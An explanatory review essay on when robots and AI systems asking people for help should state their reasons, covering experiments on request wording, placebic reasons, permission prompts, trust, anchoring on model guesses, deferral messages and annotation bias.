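| Worded for the listener | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table." | 64% |
| Written by the researchers | Named the leg, where it was and where to put it | 94% |

"Help me" did no better than guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. The template helped even though nobody outside the system knows which part is number 2, presumably because "hand me" rules out some of the videos. The method that took the listener into account did significantly better than the template. Most of its remaining errors came from ambiguous words; for example, many people confused the leg *near* the black table with the one *under* it. The researchers' own requests, which they had refined by testing them online, were hard to misunderstand.

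Sixteen people then worked alongside the real robots for 15 minutes each. They sat behind a whiteboard with a separate assembly task and helped only when a robot asked. Half heard "Please help me" and half heard requests worded for the listener. People made no errors in 57% of interventions after the bare request and 78% after the specific one (p = 0.039). But the shares that eventually succeeded within a minute, 70% and 80%, did not differ significantly.

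"Help me" thus worked far better in the room than online. In the room, people could look around and try another action if the first one failed, so they found many of the missing facts themselves, but they made errors along the way and probably took longer. Some also complained they didn't know what the robot was asking for. A more specific request should matter most when people can't look around or can't try again, such as when the helper is in a remote control room or a wrong action would damage something.

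None of these requests contained a justification. The robot did not say that it had dropped the leg or needed it for the next step. In the online test, better wording alone raised correct choices from 21% to 94%, so a designer should make sure people understand a request before adding a justification.

When a robot gives an instruction instead of facts about its situation, it has to be right about the remedy. If the leg on the black table is cracked, someone who has heard only the request will probably hand it over anyway, while someone who knows that the robot is about to screw the leg into the table top may offer a different one. The participants also found it hard to hand parts to the robots, even after practice. A person who knew that a robot only needed the leg within reach could have put it on the floor beside the robot.

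### A reason, or more evidence?

A message such as "I am on the third floor and I can't find room 312" contains both a reason for asking and a fact relevant to the answer. If people answer better after hearing it, the fact alone may explain the improvement, in which case a sign reading "third floor" could have helped them just as much.

Of the four additions in the block and corridor experiments, only the robot's uncertainty is strictly a reason for asking. Context helps the person understand what the question refers to and may also be evidence about the answer. The predicted answer is also evidence, but it may anchor the person's judgment. When the robot requests feedback, it is asking for something more. So if a combination of these additions improves accuracy, that does not show that people benefit from knowing why a robot asks.

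After a breakdown, the robot's reason for asking is harder to separate from the facts the helper needs, because the fault is both. Das and colleagues' conditions come close to separating them. "Robot could not find the object" is enough to explain why the robot has stopped, while "because the object is hidden from view" adds evidence about what to do. People identified the cause better with the addition, which suggests that the detail matters more than just being given a reason.

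The distinction also matters for what the robot learns, since extra evidence can make an answer more accurate but less useful. Suppose a robot is trying to work out which of two corridors it is in. From its record of its turns, it is 80% sure that it is in the east one. It sends a photograph to a person who can recognise the corridor from such photographs 70% of the time.

If the robot sends only the photograph, she is right 70% of the time. If it also sends the record of turns, she should say "east" even when the photograph looks more like the west corridor, because the record is the stronger evidence. She is then right 80% of the time, but the robot has learned nothing, because she gives the same answer whatever the photograph shows. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would conclude that the extra context had helped.

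The loss grows if the robot asks several people. Suppose two people see different photographs and nothing else. If both say "west", the robot can combine their answers with its own record and conclude that it is probably in the west corridor (58%). If both have also seen the record, they both say "east", and the robot may become more confident in a mistake because it counts the record three times.

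Facts that only clarify the question do not cause this problem. For example, "I mean the red block on top" makes the answer more accurate without pushing it towards any particular shape. The same is true of data the robot could not interpret itself, like the photograph. So a robot that intends to combine a person's answer with its own estimate should say what it is asking about and pass on what it can't interpret, but hold back the evidence it has already used. If it will just do what the person says, it should share everything relevant, because only the accuracy of the answer matters in that case.

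An experimenter could isolate the effect of a reason by varying the fact and the reason separately. Half the participants would see the photograph with the caption "third floor" and half without it. Within each half, some would also read that the robot is lost and needs to find room 312. If people give better answers with the caption whether or not they know that the robot is lost, the fact itself helps. If the sentence about being lost helps even those who have the caption, the reason has a separate effect.

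### Letting the helper ask

The robots in these experiments had to decide beforehand which facts to mention. Tellex and colleagues wrote a small grammar for their robots' requests, and Das and colleagues trained a network to describe six kinds of failure. A current language model could probably word either kind of message without special training. Diagnosing the fault and judging what the person doesn't know are now harder than wording the message.

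People want to know many different things about a robot. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people and sorted them into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A request for help that answered even a small part of these in advance would be too long to listen to. Das and colleagues did not study this problem, since they assumed that explanations could be any length.

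A robot that can hold a conversation could instead make a short request and supply further facts when the person asks for them. Some of Tellex and colleagues' participants responded to a request with a question, which the robots could not answer. Answering such questions would extend the principle of MYCIN's WHY command, because people could ask about anything and not only about the rule behind the question. But people will ask only if they realise they are missing something. The passer-by who gives a room number to a robot on the wrong floor has no reason to ask which floor it thinks it is on, so the robot should mention such facts unprompted.

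*Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) goes further and leaves out the direct request. The researchers built a robot resembling a delivery robot, with a peephole through which passers-by could discover what it was uncertain about. A person controlled the robot behind the scenes while the researchers observed how people on the street reacted. The design is meant to arouse curiosity and be less disruptive and pushy than a spoken request for help. But a robot that waits for someone curious informs only people already inclined to stop.

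## The case that reasons change willingness and trust more than answers

Anyone who identifies a block for a robot or hands it a table leg has already decided to help. A stated reason may matter most before that, when a passer-by is still deciding whether to stop or walk on.

The strongest form of this view treats asking as a social act. Someone who wants a favour is expected to say why, and an asker who does so seems considerate. The person being asked is then more likely to agree and to think well of the asker. But she learns nothing that bears on her answer, so she will still label a blurred shape as a bicycle if that would have been her answer before she heard the reason.

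Under the social view, but not the conversational account, a sentence with only the form of a reason could work nearly as well as a real reason. Psychologists call such a sentence a *placebic reason*, by analogy with a placebo.

### Empty reasons at a photocopier

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested reasons on 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York. An experimenter told each person how many pages she or he had and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard either a placebic reason, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a copier, or a real one, "because I'm in a rush".

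The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The researchers classed the favour as small if the other person had more pages than the experimenter, and large if the other person had fewer. The table shows how many people agreed.

| Request | Small favour | Large favour | All favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reason | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) | 37.5% |
| Placebic reason | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) | 50% |
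| Real reason | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) | 62.5% |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues explain this by a script, a well-practised habit of saying yes when someone asks for a favour and gives a reason, without thinking about the words. When the favour is larger, people pay attention and notice that the reason is empty. If people respond to machines in the same way, an empty reason might persuade more of them to click on a label, but not to guide a robot's arm through ten demonstrations.

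The finding became famous in a much stronger form. Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, criticises a news story and a business book for treating "because" as a magic word. Across all favours, the placebic reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, which could easily be due to chance. For small favours, the difference was 33 points with a standard error of 14, which is statistically significant but amounts to 14 people agreeing instead of 9.

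The theory also requires the empty reason to work better for small favours than for large ones. Gelman estimates this difference at 33 points with a standard error of 19, which is weak support. For large favours, even the advantage of giving a real reason was not significant at the 0.05 level (p between 0.05 and 0.10).

In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) repeated the experiment with changes. In her first study, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the asker gave a reason within their control ("because I don't want to wait") than when the reason was outside it ("because I feel really sick"). Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, included the original wordings and did not reproduce the original result. People evidently listened to the reason, even in a situation where they were supposed to respond automatically.

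Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. As Gelman points out, this is a much weaker claim than the one others have taken from the paper. He says only that such noisy data cannot show that Langer and colleagues were right, not that they were wrong.

Even if the effect is real, it is an effect on *compliance*, which means doing what someone asks. Unlike an answer to a query, letting a stranger use the copier first cannot be accurate or inaccurate. A person who fills in every label on a form has complied fully, even if she ticked the boxes at random.

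Two other experiments in the same paper show how easily researchers can measure willingness to respond without examining the answers. Both varied whether a letter had a familiar form, such as a polite request with a signature, rather than the reason for asking. In one, Langer and colleagues posted a pointless questionnaire, with items such as whether movies or plays are more enjoyable. Among physicians, 55% returned it when the covering letter had a familiar form and 32% when it did not. The researchers counted the returned questionnaires but did not analyse the answers.

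In the other experiment, secretaries received a memo that asked them only to return it to a room that did not exist. Nine out of ten sent it back when it looked like their usual memos, compared with 18 out of 30 when it did not. Compliance was arguably the worse response here, since a secretary who thought about the memo might have asked what it was for.

### Reasons on a phone screen

Phone apps ask for access to things such as a user's location or contacts, and developers can add a sentence that says why. Soon after Apple introduced these explanations, Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*, showed people screenshots of requests with and without a reason and asked whether they would allow access. According to Xu's student presentation on the paper, *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*,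 568 participants approved 74% of requests with a reason and 66% of those without, a significant difference.

Tan and colleagues also invented a party-planning app and wrote 14 reasons for its request. Participants rated some reasons more highly than others, but approval did not differ significantly between them. This looks like the photocopier result again, with the presence of a reason mattering regardless of its content. However, the study had 772 participants, so if each saw one of the 14 texts, only about 55 people read each. With groups that small, the researchers could easily have missed a ten-point difference.

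Later research suggests that the wording does matter. *The Power of Words* (2025) is a paper by Yusra Elbitar, a researcher at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. According to CISPA, the paper found that people's choice to allow or deny access often depends largely on how the app words its request. As examples, CISPA gives a bare statement that an app needs storage access and a request that mentions attaching photos to posts. The second gives the user a purpose she can check against what she is trying to do.

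The largest of these experiments found no effect from any of the reasons given. Berke and Johnson (2026), in *Approximate vs Precise*, showed 2,579 Android users in the United States mock location requests from three apps. A wallpaper app had no need for a location, a local news app needed only an approximate one, and a ride-share app worked better with a precise one. Each person could refuse, share an approximate location or share a precise one.

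A quarter of the participants saw no reasons. The others saw one of three kinds:

- an informative reason, such as that the ride-share app uses the location to find drivers nearby
- an uninformative reason, "Your location is needed for app functionality"
- a reason like the informative one that also mentioned advertising

Whether people allowed access depended greatly on the type of app. About 43% of people refused the wallpaper app, 17% the news app and 2% the ride-share app. Berke and Johnson did not find that the reasons affected these decisions.

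The wallpaper app comparison had enough participants that an effect as large as the 8 points in the earlier study would probably have shown up. About 645 people saw no reason, and about twice as many saw the informative reason for any given app, which gives a standard error of about 2.4 points for the wallpaper app. The result is weaker evidence about the ride-share app, which almost everyone allowed anyway. The wallpaper app's "informative" reason was also vague, since it promised only a better service, and an app that does not need a location can hardly offer a good reason.

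One explanation is that people no longer read these sentences. Only 32% of participants could identify the reason they had just seen for the ride-share app. Berke and Johnson again found no effect when they looked at that group alone, but so few people refuse a ride-share app that a reason could not have helped much. The sentences were new to iPhone users in 2014, but people have since dismissed many of them. If familiarity is the cause, a robot's first explained question may raise willingness more than its hundredth.

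The participants in these experiments were also looking at pictures, and none of their data was at risk. Researchers who followed people's decisions on their own Android phones found that users denied explained requests about half as often as unexplained ones, even after allowing for other factors. But the researchers did not decide which requests came with an explanation. Developers who explain their requests may also ask at better moments or for more sensible things, and statistical controls may not fully account for these differences.

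These studies make it likely that giving a reason sometimes makes people more willing, but the effect is too small and unreliable to treat as a rule. It is also unclear whether an empty reason would be enough. If so, developers have little incentive to write informative ones, and *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on permission explanations, notes that developers have full freedom over what the explanations say.

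Berke and Johnson's data also give a rough measure of answer quality. Permission decisions have no correct answer, but some suit the app better than others. Among those who allowed access, 91% gave the ride-share app a precise location and 71% gave the news app only an approximate one. People therefore mostly matched their choice to what the app needed, and the reasons had no detectable effect on this choice either. They probably already knew why a taxi has to find them, so they learned nothing new from the reason.

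### Trust in whoever is asking

People can value a reason without trusting the asker more. In *Making Decisions about Privacy*, Knijnenburg and Kobsa (2013) had 493 people use a mock-up of a mobile recommender system, which requested personal data in order to suggest things they might like. The system justified its requests to some of the participants.

*Reconciling Personalization with Privacy*, an account from the researchers' university, UC Irvine, describes the thinking behind such messages. A company can say why it needs the data, what the user will gain, or how many other users have disclosed theirs. A message about other users lets people copy them instead of weighing the benefits and risks themselves, and it does not explain why the system is asking.

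Participants considered the messages helpful, but overall the messages did not increase disclosure, and they lowered trust in the system and satisfaction with it. A justification may remind people that the data is sensitive, or look like an attempt to persuade them. The findings count against both the social view and the hope for better answers. They also show that asking people whether they want explanations, as the survey of physicians from MYCIN's time did, is a poor way to predict the effects of explanations.

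Researchers on expert systems proposed similar distinctions before testing them. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, observed that designers since MYCIN had taken the value of explanations for granted. They separated *feedforward* explanations, which accompany the system's request for input, from *feedback* explanations, which follow its conclusion. Their paper offers a framework for experiments but reports none. It treats users' learning, their perceptions of the system and the quality of their judgements as separate effects, so a feedforward explanation could improve perceptions without changing judgements.

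In *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, Wang and Benbasat (2007) ran a laboratory experiment with an online shopping adviser that asked shoppers about their needs and then recommended products. The adviser could explain why it asked each question, how it arrived at its recommendation, or what shoppers would give up by choosing one feature over another. The researchers measured shoppers' beliefs about the adviser's competence, benevolence (whether it acted in the shopper's interest) and integrity (whether it was honest and unbiased).

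Explaining why it asked each question increased users' belief in the adviser's benevolence. Explaining how it reached its recommendation increased their belief in both its competence and its benevolence, and explaining the trade-offs increased their belief in its integrity. It makes sense that the reasons for questions affected benevolence. If the adviser says it asks about travel because heavy cameras are tiresome to carry, a shopper learns that it is considering her needs, but not whether it knows much about cameras.

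For a company that sells advice, this kind of trust is valuable in itself. According to *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020), researchers who build explanations into advisory systems most often aim to make the system transparent, and some expect this to build trust. Their second most common aim is to help users judge whether a recommendation suits them. Both aims concern the system's advice, whereas explaining a question could also affect what the user tells the system.

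A more recent study of people who correct a model's mistakes, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), found no effect on trust. Its 107 participants checked whether a program had found the human faces in 90 photographs. Some read that the program would use their answers to update itself between rounds, and others read that researchers would receive the answers for quality control. Neither explanation was true, and the program's output was fixed in advance to be right 80% of the time.

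The stated use made no significant difference to how much people trusted the program or how accurate they thought it was (p = 0.676 for perceived accuracy). Honeycutt and colleagues had expected this, because correcting an obvious error does not feel like shaping a program to one's own taste. But people who read about the updates did not seem fully convinced that the system used their feedback correctly, rating this 4.71 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. A purpose they fully believed might have had more effect.

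The task people did mattered more than what they read about it. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Those who redrew the boxes were more likely to think the program had got worse, although it had not changed. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that spending time correcting mistakes makes them easier to remember. If so, an agent that asks mostly about its hardest cases may leave people with a poor opinion of it, however well it explains its questions.

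Telling people how their answer will be used can also raise expectations that the agent has to meet. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people trusted a decision more if someone had considered their input, and less if someone had asked for it and ignored it. A robot that says "your answer will help me find the lift" and then drives the wrong way may therefore lose more trust than one that gave no reason.

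### How willingness could improve the answers

Reasons can change answers as well as willingness and trust. Strangers in the Luxembourg Gardens, for example, told the time more precisely to someone whose appointment was close. The social view is therefore more defensible if it claims only that changes in willingness and trust are more common, or easier to produce, than changes in accuracy.

The experiments on copiers, permissions, personal data and shopping advice cannot settle even this, because none of them scored answers against a known truth. A disclosure rate does not distinguish a real age from an invented one, and a rating of the adviser does not show whether the shopper described her needs correctly. Honeycutt and colleagues knew the right answer for every photograph and used it to exclude four people who had made too many errors, but they did not compare accuracy between people who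 had read different purposes. So few people failed that the task was probably too easy to show a difference anyway.

Greater willingness to reply may also improve what an agent learns, even if nobody's answer changes. Suppose a navigation app asks 1,000 drivers whether a new route is worse than the old one, and half of them think so. These drivers are more willing to reply, so 60% of them do, compared with 20% of the others. The app receives 300 complaints and 100 favourable replies, and estimates that 75% of drivers think the new route is worse.

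Suppose the app adds that it will drop the route unless enough drivers like it, and this doubles the reply rate among drivers who like it. The favourable replies rise to 200 and the estimate falls to 60%, closer to the true 50%, even though no driver changes her answer. If the reason instead raises both reply rates by half, the app gets 600 replies but its estimate is still 75%. More replies reduce this kind of error only if they increase the share that comes from the underrepresented group.

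People who have agreed to answer may also try harder if they know why they are being asked. Someone labeling a scan may pick the first option on the list if the question seems pointless, but may look at the scan again if they understand that a person will act on the answer. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which people contributed more to social groups after learning how others used their contributions. They suggest, but did not test, that similar information might improve the quality of labels.

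Trust could also make answers more honest. A shopper who suspects that an adviser wants to sell her the most expensive camera may say she has $400 when she would spend $600. If she believes the adviser is acting in her interest, she may give the true figure and receive a better recommendation. To test whether the belief that Wang and Benbasat measured is linked to more accurate answers, an experimenter could compare people's stated budgets with what they later spend.

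Readiness and care occurred together when Rosenthal and colleagues' robots expressed uncertainty. The readiness may not have caused the care, since the uncertainty could have produced each separately.

Simply comparing explained with unexplained questions would not reveal the cause, because the reason can change both who answers and how they answer. An experimenter could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to one of three groups and scoring the answers against a known truth:

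- Group A hears the reason before deciding whether to help.
- Group B agrees to help first and hears the reason just before the question.
- Group C never hears the reason.

People in groups B and C have the same information when they decide whether to help, so the two groups should contain similar people, and any difference in their accuracy comes from how the reason affects the answer. People in groups A and B all know the reason when they answer, so any difference between those groups comes mainly from who agreed to help.

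Suppose 75% of answers are correct in group C, 85% in group B and 80% in group A. The reason then raises accuracy by 10 points among the same sort of people, but it also draws in people who know less, which lowers the average by 5 points. An experimenter who compared only groups A and C would see a 5-point gain and underestimate how much the reason helped those who would have answered anyway.

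## The case that explanations bias and burden the person answering

A reason that makes people more careful can also reveal which answer the agent expects. Suppose a classifier sends a radiologist a scan with a note that its tentative label is "malignant" because of a dark patch near the edge. She now knows what makes the scan difficult, but also what the classifier's guess is and why. Critics of explained queries object that seeing the guess biases people towards it, and that the explanation takes time to read even when it doesn't bias them.

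Anchoring is a bigger problem for queries than for ordinary advice, because a learner that asks where it is least certain will display guesses barely better than chance. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on her own, and adopts the displayed guess on 30% of questions, regardless of whether it is right. Her accuracy rises to 77.5% if the guesses are right 95% of the time, but falls to 64% if they are right half the time. In the second case, each of her answers carries about 0.06 bits of information, compared with 0.12 when she answers alone.

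### Showing the guess so that people can correct it

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) argue for showing people both the learner's guess and the reasons for it, because a learner can be right for the wrong reasons. For example, a program that sorts online posts into "atheism" and "Christian" may classify a post correctly because it contains the word "Tuesday". A person who supplies only the label confirms the program's answer and never finds out that its reason was wrong.

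Their method, CAIPI, repeats the following steps:

1. The learner picks the unlabelled case from which it expects to learn most.
2. It predicts the label.
3. A separate program called LIME explains the prediction. It alters the case in many small ways, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model that shows which few words or parts of the image mattered most.
4. The person sees the case, the prediction and the explanation, and corrects what is wrong.
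5. The program turns corrections of the explanation into extra training examples.
6. The learner trains again on everything it has.

In the fourth step, if the prediction is wrong, the person gives the right label and can ignore the explanation. If both are right, she does nothing. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts that should not have counted. The program then makes copies of the case with the same label but something else in place of the marked parts. Several copies of the post with other words in place of "Tuesday" make the learner less likely to rely on that word. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) applies the same loop to deep networks.

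All of Teso and Kersting's evidence that corrections improve learning comes from simulated users, who always gave the right label and marked every irrelevant part. In one test, each training picture of clothes had a small patch in a corner whose shade gave away the label, while in the test pictures the shade was random. The trained network got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one corrected copy of each training picture raised this to 82%. This test involved no queries, since the corrections covered the whole training set. When a learner did choose its own queries, the corrections moved one kind of classifier towards the intended rule but had little effect on another.

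The study's only human participants were 17 students, who looked at records of a model learning to classify tiny black-and-white images and filled in a questionnaire about trust. Without explanations, 35% believed that the model had learned the correct rule. The share rose to 65% when the explanations came to match the rule and fell to 12% when they did not, although the model's predictions were the same each time. The explanations affected what the students believed about the model, but the students did not label anything themselves, so the questionnaire could not show whether explanations would have improved anyone's labels.

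Teso and Kersting expected that explanations would also improve people's feedback by drawing attention to the parts of a case the model relies on. They noted that a new model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may confuse people, so they suggested showing them only after some rounds of training. That would avoid the worst explanations, but a trained model still asks about the cases that are hardest for it, where its predictions are still poor.

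### Teaching a model to judge incomes

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested a similar design on people who did the labelling. Participants read profiles from census data, with details such as age, education and occupation, and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers chose this task because common sense helps but people still make mistakes. Participants first practised on 20 profiles with feedback and could consult a table of income statistics throughout.

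The researchers divided 36 people recruited online into three groups of 12:

- One group saw only the profile.
- Another also saw the model's prediction and judged whether it was correct.
- The third saw the profile, the prediction and a bar chart of the five features that had influenced the prediction most.

Each participant answered 20 queries for each of two models. The early model had started from two labelled profiles and was 50% to 55% accurate, while the late model had already been trained on 200 correct answers and was about 80% accurate. Both models queried the profiles for which their predictions were least certain and retrained after every answer.

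| Model | What people saw | Correct labels | Labels that matched the prediction | Model's gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | Profile only | 66.7% | 55.0% | 13.7 |
| Early | Profile and prediction | 62.1% | 58.3% | 11.7 |
| Early | Profile, prediction and explanation | 63.3% | 62.9% | 11.8 |
| Late | Profile only | 54.2% | 47.9% | 0.1 |
| Late | Profile and prediction | 58.8% | 55.8% | 0.2 |
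| Late | Profile, prediction and explanation | 55.0% | 60.0% | −0.2 |

The explanation did not make the labels more accurate overall, and the models learned about equally well in all three groups. Each percentage in the table comes from 240 labels, so the difference between any two has a standard error of at least 4 points. The gaps in accuracy could easily be due to chance. People labelled the late model's queries less accurately than the early model's, which would be expected if a learner's questions get harder as it improves.

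The share of labels that matched the prediction rose with each addition. People who saw only the profile could not have copied the model, yet their labels still matched its prediction 55% and 48% of the time. The increases are consistent with anchoring, but Ghai and colleagues report no significant overall difference between the groups.

The clearer effect depended on how much people knew about the task, as measured by their scores in a practice round. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding the explanation improved the labels of people who had scored well and worsened the labels of those who had scored badly (p = 0.03). The less knowledgeable group was also more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong (p = 0.05). Ghai and colleagues had expected explanations to help this group most. But it takes knowledge to notice that a chart gives too much weight to marital status,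 and to people without that knowledge the chart may make the model's guess look well supported.

The explanations did make people's trust match the model's quality better. People who saw them trusted the early model less than the other groups did, and their trust rose for the late model. Showing the prediction alone had no such effect. Participants with no experience of AI trusted the model very highly when they saw only profiles, and much less when they saw explanations. Trust that tracks the model's quality would help someone decide when to stop teaching it.

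Explanations also raised mental workload, but only for people who knew something about AI (p = 0.04), perhaps because they examined the charts more closely. Explanations lowered satisfaction only among people who scored low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone tends to engage in demanding thinking (p = 0.05). Some of these differences between types of participant may not hold up in a larger study, because each group had only 12 people, there were several comparisons, and the p-values were close to 0.05.

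The charts explained only the model's predictions, so the study is evidence about showing people a prediction and the reasons for it, not about telling them why an agent is asking.

It also casts doubt on how well Teso and Kersting's corrections would work outside simulations. People rated explanations higher when the prediction was correct, so they could partly tell good reasons from bad ones. But their comments typically mentioned a single feature, and they most often wanted its weight adjusted rather than the feature removed. CAIPI's simulated users pointed out every irrelevant part, so corrections from real people would probably teach the learner less.

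### Admitting uncertainty without showing the guess

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) separately varied whether people learned that a model was unsure and whether they saw its prediction. The model sorted photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti by whether they contained an animal, and deferred about 1% of them to people. On a large test set, it was right about 98% of the time on the photographs it kept and 58% of the time on those it deferred.

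The researchers showed 198 people 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half of them. Each person saw 20 photographs with each kind of message.

| Message | Example | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 58.4% |
| Deferral only | "AI model deferred." | 61.9% |
| Guess only | "AI model predicts no animal present." | about 56.5% |
| Both | "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present." | about 59% |

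The last two figures are estimates based on the researchers' averages for all messages with a deferral (60.4%) and all messages with a guess (57.8%).

People answered most accurately when they were told that the model had deferred but did not see its guess. Their accuracy was 3.5 points higher than with no message, a small but statistically significant gain (p < 0.001). By the formula for answers with errors, this roughly doubles the information in each answer, from 0.02 to 0.04 bits. Across the whole experiment, telling people about the deferral raised accuracy and showing them the guess lowered it.

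The guess did the most damage when it was wrong and came without a warning. On photographs the model had misjudged, people who saw only its guess were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. With the other messages, including the one that combined the guess with the deferral, they were right about half the time. People were also more likely to follow the guess when they felt unsure about a photograph.

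Wrong guesses did more harm than right guesses did good, even though there were equal numbers of each, because people and the model tended to misjudge the same photographs. Without any message, about 70% of people's answers were already correct on the photographs the model got right, so a correct guess could fix only the remaining 30%. On the photographs the model got wrong, 55% of people's answers were correct, and a wrong guess could spoil any of them. A guess should do less harm, and might even help, if the machine is good at the cases people find hard. This may partly explain why predicted answers helped in Rosenthal and Dey's labelling studies.

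Bondi and colleagues think the word "deferred" made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but they did not record how long people took. They also did not tell participants that every photograph was deferred, so the message may have worked by making half the photographs seem harder than the rest. A learner that asks only about hard cases would attach the same message to every question, and people might soon ignore it. The researchers doubt that their results would hold for other data and uses.

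A larger medical experiment partly supports this doubt. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. A patient may have any combination of them, and each requires its own treatment. The clinicians first treated three patients without help, then six more with a model that estimated how likely each cause was. For half of the clinicians, the researchers replaced the model's wrong estimates, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

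| Decisions on which the model was mostly wrong | Correct | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Estimate shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Estimate withheld, deferral stated | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong estimates clearly misled the clinicians. Withholding them brought unneeded treatments back to the normal level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong estimates. They apparently took "the model defers to you" as a hint that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly more difficult when the model deferred.

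Jabbour and colleagues offer another explanation, which may account for why the results differed from those of the animal photograph study. Their model deferred on some causes while still showing its estimates for others. A clinician who sees a high estimate for pneumonia next to a deferral on heart failure may treat the pneumonia and stop there. Participants in the photograph study had only one thing to judge, so no other estimate could distract them. The medical experiment can't separate the two explanations, because no group had the same estimates withheld without a message. It does show that an agent that asks about one part of a case should be careful about what it displays on the rest.

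### Asking for an answer before showing the guess

If people have to see the model's guess, they could commit to their own answer first. Ghai and colleagues recommend this for active learning, and recent studies of annotation suggest why it matters. Many organisations now have a language model label their data and pay people to check the labels, so the checkers see the model's guess on every item.

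Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much seeing an AI's suggestions changes the labels people choose. In the study, 410 people recruited online sorted quotations from community discussions, mostly about vaccination in New York, by theme. Five people labelled each quotation, and the researchers kept the labels that at least three of them chose. Without seeing the suggestions, people chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4, now an old model, had suggested for the vaccination quotations. When people saw the suggestions, they chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. In one version, people were told that the suggestions came from an AI.

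GPT-4's suggestions saved no time. People spent an average of 54 seconds on a quotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though some of the extra time was spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People felt more confident in their answers when they had suggestions.

These themes are partly a matter of opinion, so the study cannot show that the labels got worse. But the suggestions changed what someone would conclude from the labels. People working alone applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations, while people who saw the suggestions applied it to 19. GPT-4's F1 score also rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers scored it against labels it had influenced. A learner trained on such labels would largely be learning from its own suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence or several alternatives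 might weaken the effect, but they did not test this.

People also miss errors in tasks that have a correct answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's annotations of emissions data tables. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables didn't affect how people handled the next seven, so a designer can't count on a few early mistakes to make people more careful.

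In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what short texts in several languages reveal about the speaker, and saw a language model's labels only after making their own first judgement. The model's labels were still useful because they drew attention to things people had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. The researchers chose this order as a precaution and did not compare it with showing the labels from the start, so it is unclear how much bias it prevented.

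An agent that uses this method should store both answers. The first is independent of the agent's guess, so the agent can combine it with that guess without counting the same evidence twice. The second may be more accurate, especially if the model detects things people miss, but training on it alone would bring back some of the anchoring. The method also takes longer, since people have to consider each case twice.

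People can also give their reasons without seeing the model's. In *Active Learning++* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020), the person labels a profile and then ranks its features by how much they mattered to her answer. Several models vote on what to ask next, and those whose rankings match hers get more weight. In a simulation, this method needed about 12 queries to reach a level of performance that took an ordinary learner 26. The annotator was again a computer model, which ranked every feature consistently. Real people may find ranking more tiring than labeling.

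### When a reason is worth reading

Withholding the guess removes a source of bias, but the person still has to read whatever explanation is left. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that a robot should justify itself only when the benefit outweighs the interruption. Their robots are drones that give advice rather than ask questions. They search an area for hidden targets and recommend routes to a human teammate, updating the routes as they learn more. The teammate may disregard a sudden change of route if the drones never give reasons, but may stop listening if they give one every time.

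The robot estimates the benefit from two kinds of mismatch. D is the difference between the reward the robot expects from its route and the reward the person expects from hers. T measures how far the two routes diverge, with differences close to the person counting more. The value of a justification is then

V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT)

where the designer sets α, β, γ and κ for the task. The robot speaks up only if V is greater than the cost C. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that D is 1, T is 6, α is 1, β is 0.5, and γ and κ are both 0.4. The three terms are 1, 3 and 2.8, so V is 3. The robot justifies its new route if the interruption costs 2 but not if it costs 4. The robot cannot observe what the person expects, so it assumes that she is still following the last route it recommended.

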